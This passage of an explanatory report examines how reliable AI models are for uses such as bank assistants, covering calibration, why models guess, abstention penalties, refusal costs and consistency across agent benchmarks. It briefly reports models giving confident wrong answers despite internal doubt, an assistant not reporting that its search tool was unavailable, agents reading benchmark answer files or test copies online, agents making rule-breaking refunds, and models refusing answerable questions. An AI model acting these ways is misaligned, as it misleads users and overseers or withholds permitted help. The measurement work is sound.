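| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models below the guessing baseline, but its stated confidence was still better than giving every answer the same figure. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was much worse than that, and a customer would have done better to ignore it and assume that every answer had a 55% chance of being right.

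The volunteer gained the most from varying their confidence and had the lowest ECE. (The paper gives an overall figure of 70.5% for the volunteer, but its four category scores average 66%. The volunteer's gain is the largest using either figure.) One person can't represent people in general, and the volunteer could look things up.

The design of the test probably makes the best models look more useful than they would be in a bank. A model can do well by recognising the type of question, for example by stating 25% confidence for every question about a kiosk in Madrid. Bank customers' questions are much more alike, and an assistant has to distinguish the fees it has right from those it has wrong. The test questions are also private, which keeps them out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking them.

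Michael and colleagues tested 11 older models, from 2024 and 2025, on many more questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their answers were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was false. They were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for most of them.

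Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence follows accuracy only loosely, without any wish to impress. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, but its confidence moves only half as far from the 75% average as its accuracy does. It will state 85% on the easy questions, which is 10 points too low, and 65% on the hard ones, which is 10 points too high. The overall gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how many hard questions the test contains, and the 9-point difference would not be the same in a bank.

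To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. It gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at which they will die. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the real chance, which is

Σ S_i × q_i,

added up over every age i in the allowed range. S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. A guess within 20 years for a man who is already 80 is almost sure to be right. A guess within one year for a man of unknown age is almost sure to be wrong.

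When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. When 20 years were allowed, their confidence was too low, at 80.5% compared with a real chance of 92.0%. The five reasoning models were far better calibrated than the six others. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, with average chances of being right of 54.2% and 52.8%, close to the highest possible 56.8%. But the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, while the others' was 66.5%. Claude Haiku 3, the most extreme case, was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

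Reasoning may not explain all of the difference, since several of the other models were also smaller or older. ConfidenceBench offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model, GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, and was 0.121 at the high one. Some reasoning seems to help, but more doesn't necessarily help further.

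The models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their LifeEval estimates, and some of them did so every time. The reasoning models did so in 61.1% of cases. This rounding matters when a user applies a strict threshold. In the savings example, the customer needs more than 97.5%, and the only multiple of 5% above that is 100%, so a model that always rounds this way can pass the threshold only by claiming to be certain.

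Both studies have limitations. LifeEval is an unusual task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which a customer might have found the most helpful. Neither study includes the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026, so a company checking their calibration would look first in the developers' own reports.

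### What developers publish

A model's published report may not show how well calibrated the model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though each report gave results on dozens of other tests. The earlier GPT-4 report did include a calibration result, but reports on later releases did not. They describe their review as illustrative and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

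Developers have since covered related matters in reports on newer models. For the hallucination section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did both less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure captures how sure the wrong answers sounded.

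Another test in the same document is closer to the question. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Customers would want to know this, but an assistant could report every broken tool and still misjudge how likely its answers are to be right.

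Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a chapter on honesty and hallucinations, but no heading in its table of contents mentions calibration. Its summary reports that when Mythos 5.1 had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

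Figures like these don't measure how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose assistant B starts answering the 20 doubtful questions it used to decline. It will give ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so its score for right answers minus wrong ones will stay at 80. Its confidence in each answer could be the same as before, with the only change being a lower confidence threshold for answering.

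Developers can easily repair the omission for tests with a single right answer, because they already mark each answer and only have to ask the model for a confidence figure as well. Longer replies are harder because they can contain several claims. If a bank's assistant explains a fee, an exception and a deadline in one paragraph, the customer can't tell from a single confidence figure which of the three to check.

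Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each one, then compared the claims with Wikipedia articles. The model's average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that the articles supported and 83% for the five that they contradicted. One of those five had a confidence of at least 90%. The articles neither supported nor contradicted the other 12 claims.

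## Why do models guess, and what makes them hold back?

An assistant whose confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong can still do harm if it gives customers the doubtful answers anyway. It could instead abstain, meaning decline to answer or pass the question to a person. But models often guess, even when told not to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, think models give such answers because next-word training produces some false statements and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing.

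### Errors from next-word training

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce errors even if every statement in the text were true. Their proof links producing true statements to telling true statements from false ones.

Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can sort the list if a program counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Let m be the share of statements that this method sorts wrongly. The share of false statements that the model produces when it generates text is then at least

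2m − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cut-off. The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, and next-word training pushes δ towards zero. A model that sorts 10% of statements wrongly will therefore produce falsehoods roughly 20% of the time or more.

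Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get one right only if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text by counting the facts that appear exactly once, an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after next-word training. It will hardly ever get Einstein's wrong, because that date appears many times. A charge that a bank mentions on only one page of its website is more like an obscure person's birthday than Einstein's.

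*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as a fact only if it was in the source texts. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" by producing a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version drops this definition, but it still applies only to the first stage of training. It also doesn't imply that hallucinations are inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

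### Tests that reward guessing

Later training removes many of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest survive partly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On average, a guess therefore scores higher than declining to answer, even if it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for declining.

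OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks above GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. When o4-mini answers, it is right 24% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

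The incentive to guess on such tests follows arithmetically from how they are scored, but its effect on commercial models is harder to establish. Developers can reward abstention in their own training however public tests are scored. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on this test than the model before it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for errors and stating it in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right can expect to score

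p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

If t is 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. One with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should decline to answer.

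In the savings example, the customer needed a 97.5% chance of a right answer before acting without a check, and the matching penalty for a wrong answer is 39 points. A right answer saves her the $5 check, while a wrong one leaves her $195 worse off than checking would have, which is 39 times as much.

With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions on the SimpleQA results and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −56. A program that declined every question would score zero. But neither model had been told about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring rule stated in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and hold back when mistakes have serious consequences.

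*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) reports tests on four commercial models. Stating a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions. With penalties of 3 and 9, the models declined more questions but still answered too many, and all four scored below zero.

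The researchers acknowledge that customers rarely tell an assistant how sure it has to be before it answers. A deployer can specify this in the assistant's standing instructions, but these results suggest that an instruction alone is not enough when errors have serious consequences.

### Passing doubtful questions to a person

A deployer can also enforce the threshold outside the model through selective answering, where the assistant answers only when its confidence is high enough and other questions go to staff. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more work for the staff.

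Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 questions. Its records show that 600 of its answers have a 99% chance of being right, 200 have a 90% chance, 100 have a 70% chance and 100 have a 40% chance. A staff member's time costs $5 per question, and their answers are always right. The table shows the bank's total cost if each wrong answer costs it $20 or $200.

| Threshold | Answered by the assistant | Wrong among those | Cost at $20 per error | Cost at $200 per error |
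|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 11.6% | $2,320 | $23,200 |
| 50% | 900 | 6.2% | $1,620 | $11,700 |
| 75% | 800 | 3.3% | $1,520 | $6,200 |
| 97.5% | 600 | 1.0% | $2,120 | $3,200 |

The cheapest threshold is 75% when an error costs $20 and 97.5% when it costs $200. Both match the rule from the savings example. Having staff answer everything would cost $5,000.

At the 75% threshold, the assistant passes 200 questions to staff, 110 of which it would have answered correctly. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) uses two measures that would help a bank track this. One is the share of abstentions that prevented an error, here 90 out of 200, or 45%. The other is the share of potential errors that abstention prevented, here 90 out of 116, or 78%.

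The method depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If an assistant always states 90% confidence, any threshold sends staff either every question or none. Staff time also limits which thresholds the bank can use. If its staff can take only 200 of the 1,000 questions, the bank can't use the 97.5% threshold, however much errors cost.

The *Nature* experiment included a simple form of selective answering. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores.)

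| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and prevented errors on 30% of the questions. A bank would probably welcome that trade-off, but all of these models would drop on an ordinary leaderboard. Many errors remained because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

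### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should abstain because the question can't be answered as it stands. For example, an owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lacked necessary details, some rested on a false premise, and others concerned things nobody knows. A model could pass by asking for the missing detail, pointing out the problem or admitting it didn't know. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

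Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics, the subject of much of their training. The researchers had made some problems unsolvable by deleting everything before the final question, and the models often invented the missing information. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose, but its rate of abstention stayed the same or fell.

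The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, but the models still answered it.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. They tested versions of one open model, Tülu 3, saved after each stage of its training, and abstention got worse after the stage that used this reward. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more directly than a comparison of finished products, because the same model was tested before and after that stage.

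Reasoning doesn't always make models abstain less. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. SimpleQA tests whether a model can recall a fact, while many AbstentionBench questions test whether it can detect missing information, so a model could get better at one and worse at the other. All of these models are now old. The most practical result for deployers may be that a system prompt describing when not to answer made models abstain more without causing many needless refusals.

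### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that penalises guessing. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health and other subjects (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, without search tools, and are told that it is better to decline than to be wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, equal to the credit for a right one.

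When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores have since risen a lot. In *v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the score each model would get with a penalty of 3. The GPT-5.5 figures come from an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. The two newest models were tested on a revised set of questions, so comparisons with the older two are rough.

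| | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October 2026) | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than any other model in the October results, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers as Carbon. The better choice depends on how much harm an error does. With the savings customer's penalty of 39, even Carbon would score far below zero, so she should still check answers to questions this hard. Her own questions are probably easier, and the bank's assistant can look up the bank's terms.

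Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It isn't the share of answers that are wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model failed to get right:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the October results, at 4%. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the lowest was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate means little without the share of right answers.

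Newer models don't always decline more, as Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 showed.

### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also change the reward that a model receives during training. Damani and colleagues devised the reward described earlier, which gives a point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for misjudged confidence. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the average reward works out as

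q² − (c − q)².

As with the Brier score, the model does best when its stated confidence, c, equals q, the probability that its answer is correct. Its expected reward is then q², so it still gains by finding better answers. Giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence gets no reward.

The reward worked better when Wang and colleagues first taught models to use a wider range of confidence levels. They trained the models on mathematics, not general reasoning, but calibration and discrimination improved overall across 16 sets of test questions that covered both.

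Honest confidence therefore seems to carry over from mathematics to other reasoning problems, at least in small models and when a program can check the answers. Answering a question about a bank's fees depends more on recalling or finding the right document than on working through steps. It is unclear whether the training would help there, so a bank would have to test it on its own customers' questions.

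### The cost of declining

A model that often declines to answer may hallucinate less, but it is also less useful, and its customers may go elsewhere. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, matched the facts equally often, but Llama declined more and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with Gemma's 59%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, a rate that would leave many of a bank's customers needing to phone instead of using its assistant.

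Instructions to abstain can also stop a model from giving answers it would have got right. In a 50-question test from *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), such an instruction eliminated hallucinations from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

These studies count refusals and errors but don't track whether anyone stopped using a product. The commercial worry is still worth taking seriously, because customers notice a refusal at once but may discover a wrong answer months later or never. A company could therefore lose more customers when its model declines to answer than when it guesses, even if the guesses do those customers more harm, in which case the market would reward guessing much as the tests do.

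How much a customer loses when a model refuses to answer depends on what she gets instead. If a member of staff takes over, the customer loses a few minutes. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that declines to answer should at least tell people where to find reliable information.

Even a helpful refusal can contain mistakes, though. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and examined 64 replies in which they declined to answer. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 contained false information. For example, a bank's assistant might correctly say that it can't find a customer's account type and then quote the wrong charge for a similar one.

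## Does a model behave the same way every time?

An AI assistant may answer correctly when a bank tests whether it knows if a customer can close a fixed-term account early, then give a wrong answer to the next customer who asks. The bank can't detect this inconsistency by testing each question once, and customers can't detect it either because they normally ask only once.

### Why identical requests give different results

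A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token. In practice, the same request can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and so should give the same answer every time.

When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, they set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but results still varied from run to run. One reason is that a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on the timing of the chips and on how many other requests the server is handling, so a customer's answer may depend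 on how busy the service is.

These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. If a difference leads the model to choose "yes" instead of "no", the model builds the rest of the answer on "yes". An agent's runs can differ even more, because a slightly different search returns different documents. Rabanser and colleagues couldn't set the temperature of reasoning models, so some of the variation in those models may come from random sampling.

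Over longer periods the system itself changes, as developers update models and deployers edit their instructions and documents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, so a company should retest whatever a change affects. *Jagged competencies* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts about the same documents for fifteen weeks, and found that consistency also differed significantly between models.

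### Average success and repeated success

Two assistants can each complete 90% of their tasks but differ in consistency. A variable assistant has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a steady one always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. An ordinary test would give them the same score.

If a bank runs one task eight times, the variable assistant has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding every time. The steady assistant succeeds every time on 90% of tasks. Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds, which favours the variable assistant.

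Rabanser and colleagues use a measure called outcome consistency. If an assistant succeeds at a task with probability p, its results have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

An assistant's overall score is the average of its scores on all tasks. The variable assistant gets (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. The steady one gets 1 on every task, including those it always fails, because failing every time is also consistent.

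| | Variable assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in a row | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The steady assistant is easier to manage, because the bank can run each task once, find the ones it fails, and give those to staff. But the bank could improve the variable assistant by running it three times on each task and taking the majority answer, which would be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Repetition wouldn't correct the steady assistant's errors. It also works poorly for agents that take actions, because a bank can't, for example, issue a refund three times and keep the most common result.

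### Ten identical questions to ChatGPT

Real models make both kinds of error. In *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), Cicek, Ulu and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical words and compared the answers with the articles' findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

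| Share of hypotheses | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The paper gives GPT-5 mini's consistency as 86.8%, which is the share of hypotheses it got right every time plus the share it got wrong every time. The 72.9% figure, which is sometimes mistaken for consistency, leaves out the answers that were consistently wrong. In *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, Cicek told The Brighter Side of News that several hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

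Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask important questions several times and compare the answers. In their own results, this would not have revealed about 70% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers. About 20% of all the model's answers were wrong, and 13.9 of those 20 percentage points came from hypotheses that it got wrong every time.

Most of the persistent errors seem to come from a tendency to answer "true". GPT-5 mini answered correctly only 16.4% of the time when the research had not supported the hypothesis. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so the research must have supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "true" would have been right at least 76% of the time and perfectly consistent, so GPT-5 mini hardly improved on it. The paper's adjustment for guessing, which lowers 80% to 60%, assumes that a guesser would be right half the time and so overstates the model's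 performance.

The study covers only two versions of ChatGPT and an unusual task, and its findings could be wrong, but it is useful evidence against treating consistency as a sign of knowledge.

### Testing agents on four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues tested consistency alongside robustness, predictability and safety, the other three components of reliability. They borrowed these components from industries with strict standards. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires flight-critical software to run the same way every time, and aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. The researchers turned the four components into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

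| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, take the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two |
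| Safety | How often a run breaks no rule, and how severe the violations are |

The researchers used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer, looking up bookings, and making changes or refunds. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one right answer. The researchers made tools fail with 20% probability, reworded each task five ways, and asked each agent after it finished how confident it was. Another language model judged whether agents had broken any rules.

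The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average score.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely noticeable ones on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, shows the same pattern. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

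The table gives τ-bench scores for six models. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from the tracker's pages *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the Google figures from its *Provider* page.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Reworded instructions | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
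| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest of the six, is more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that a larger model's runs differ more because it can approach a task in more ways.

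Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.84, which means its accuracy dropped from 82% to about 69%. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could therefore get a worse result. The metric compares averages, so it might miss some of these cases. If rewording makes an agent fail one customer and succeed with another, the agent's score doesn't change.

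Calibration here is 1 minus the expected calibration error described earlier. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence was off by an average of 67 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's by 11. Discrimination has no such clear trend. It rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 but fell across the three Gemini models. On GAIA, it fell from 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ties may explain part of the fall. When a successful run and a failed run have the same confidence, the paper's formula gives no credit, while the usual formula gives half, so a model that often states the same confidence gets a lower score.

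Agents repeated their choice of actions more consistently than the order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for using the same kinds of action across runs and 0.61 for using them in the same order. The order hardly matters for some work, but a bank must verify a caller's identity before it discusses the account.

The newest models broke rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all models. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench runs, and the average severity of those violations was 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is severe. Its combined safety score is nevertheless 0.96, because the score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity.

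### Has reliability stopped improving?

Rabanser and colleagues describe a plateau across the industry. The way they combine the metrics partly determines how flat it looks. The results below, averaged over both benchmarks, compare the tracker's least accurate agent with one of its most accurate.

| | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
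| Least accurate agent | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Second-ranked agent | 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Accuracy is almost five times as high, while overall reliability is only a quarter higher. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability average, and the weaker agent already scored 0.92 for it, which left almost no room for improvement. Predictability nearly doubled. The figures therefore show rapid progress or almost none, depending on whether a reader cares mainly about predictability or robustness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective, and advise companies to look at the metrics that matter for their own use.

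Some of the improvement in predictability comes from higher accuracy. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so an agent that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence scores higher as that accuracy rises above 50%. On τ-bench, this strategy would have given GPT-5.2 a score of 0.76 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.84. Their actual scores were 0.69 and 0.84, so about half of the improvement between them comes from higher accuracy and half from better confidence estimates. GPT-5.5's estimates were still barely more informative than stating its average accuracy every time.

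The consistency score can hide progress. When an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0. The score returns to 1 only when the agent completes the task every time. A group of models could therefore improve a great deal while their average consistency stays flat.

The published τ-bench figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all three end the same way and 1/9 if one differs. GPT-5.2's overall consistency score of 0.795 therefore means that six tasks had mixed results, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that five did. Combined with the accuracy figures, these counts show that GPT-5.2 completed 12 or 13 tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed 18 or 19.

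The newer model improved by one task on the consistency score, but the share of tasks a company could have counted on it to complete rose from about half to about 70%. A bank choosing an agent would care more about the second figure, though 26 tasks are too few to measure either one precisely.

A few runs also make an agent look steadier than it is. An agent that succeeded at every task by the toss of a coin should score 0, but in three runs it will sometimes get three successes or three failures by luck. Its expected score is

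(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K,

where K is the number of runs. With p at 50% and K at 3, that is 0.33. The variable assistant from the earlier example would score 0.76 instead of 0.64, almost the same as Claude 3 Haiku.

Faults in the benchmarks have also distorted the results. In the original τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, some of the faulty answer keys required actions that broke the airline's policy, such as cancelling a flight that customers weren't allowed to cancel. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rises from 53% on the full set to 72% on the clean one, and its calibration score rises from 0.56 to 0.77. As with the faulty trivia key described earlier, wrong keys had made confident agents look overconfident. But consistency and robustness did not reliably improve on the clean set,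 so the faulty tasks don't explain why those scores are low.

On GAIA, errors raised some scores and lowered others. Agents could open a file containing the answers or find copies of the test online, which made some agents look better than they were. Agents also failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, because a piece of software was missing. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of the paper.

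They also corrected the consistency formula after four readers independently pointed out a mistake. The original formula gave a task zero unless every run ended the same way. *New Paper*, the project's account of its first results, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, which was in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. The tracker's corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the change in formula.

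The evidence suggests that reliability has plateaued only in some respects. Calibration and rule-following have improved, and newer models can complete more τ-bench tasks without failing on any attempt. Discrimination has not improved reliably, and neither has consistency on open-ended work. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5's consistency score, averaged over outcomes, actions and resources, is 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable overall on GAIA than its predecessor.

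Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, reports similar results from its own benchmark of routine office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 came first among 18 models, completing 52% of tasks five times out of five and about 60% under the most generous scoring method. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would complete only 8% of them five times out of five, so Toloka's description of the model as roughly a coin flip is misleading. GPT-5.5 evidently completes about half the tasks consistently and fails most of the others consistently, so a company could get good use from it by finding out which tasks it can do.

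### Longer tasks and human review

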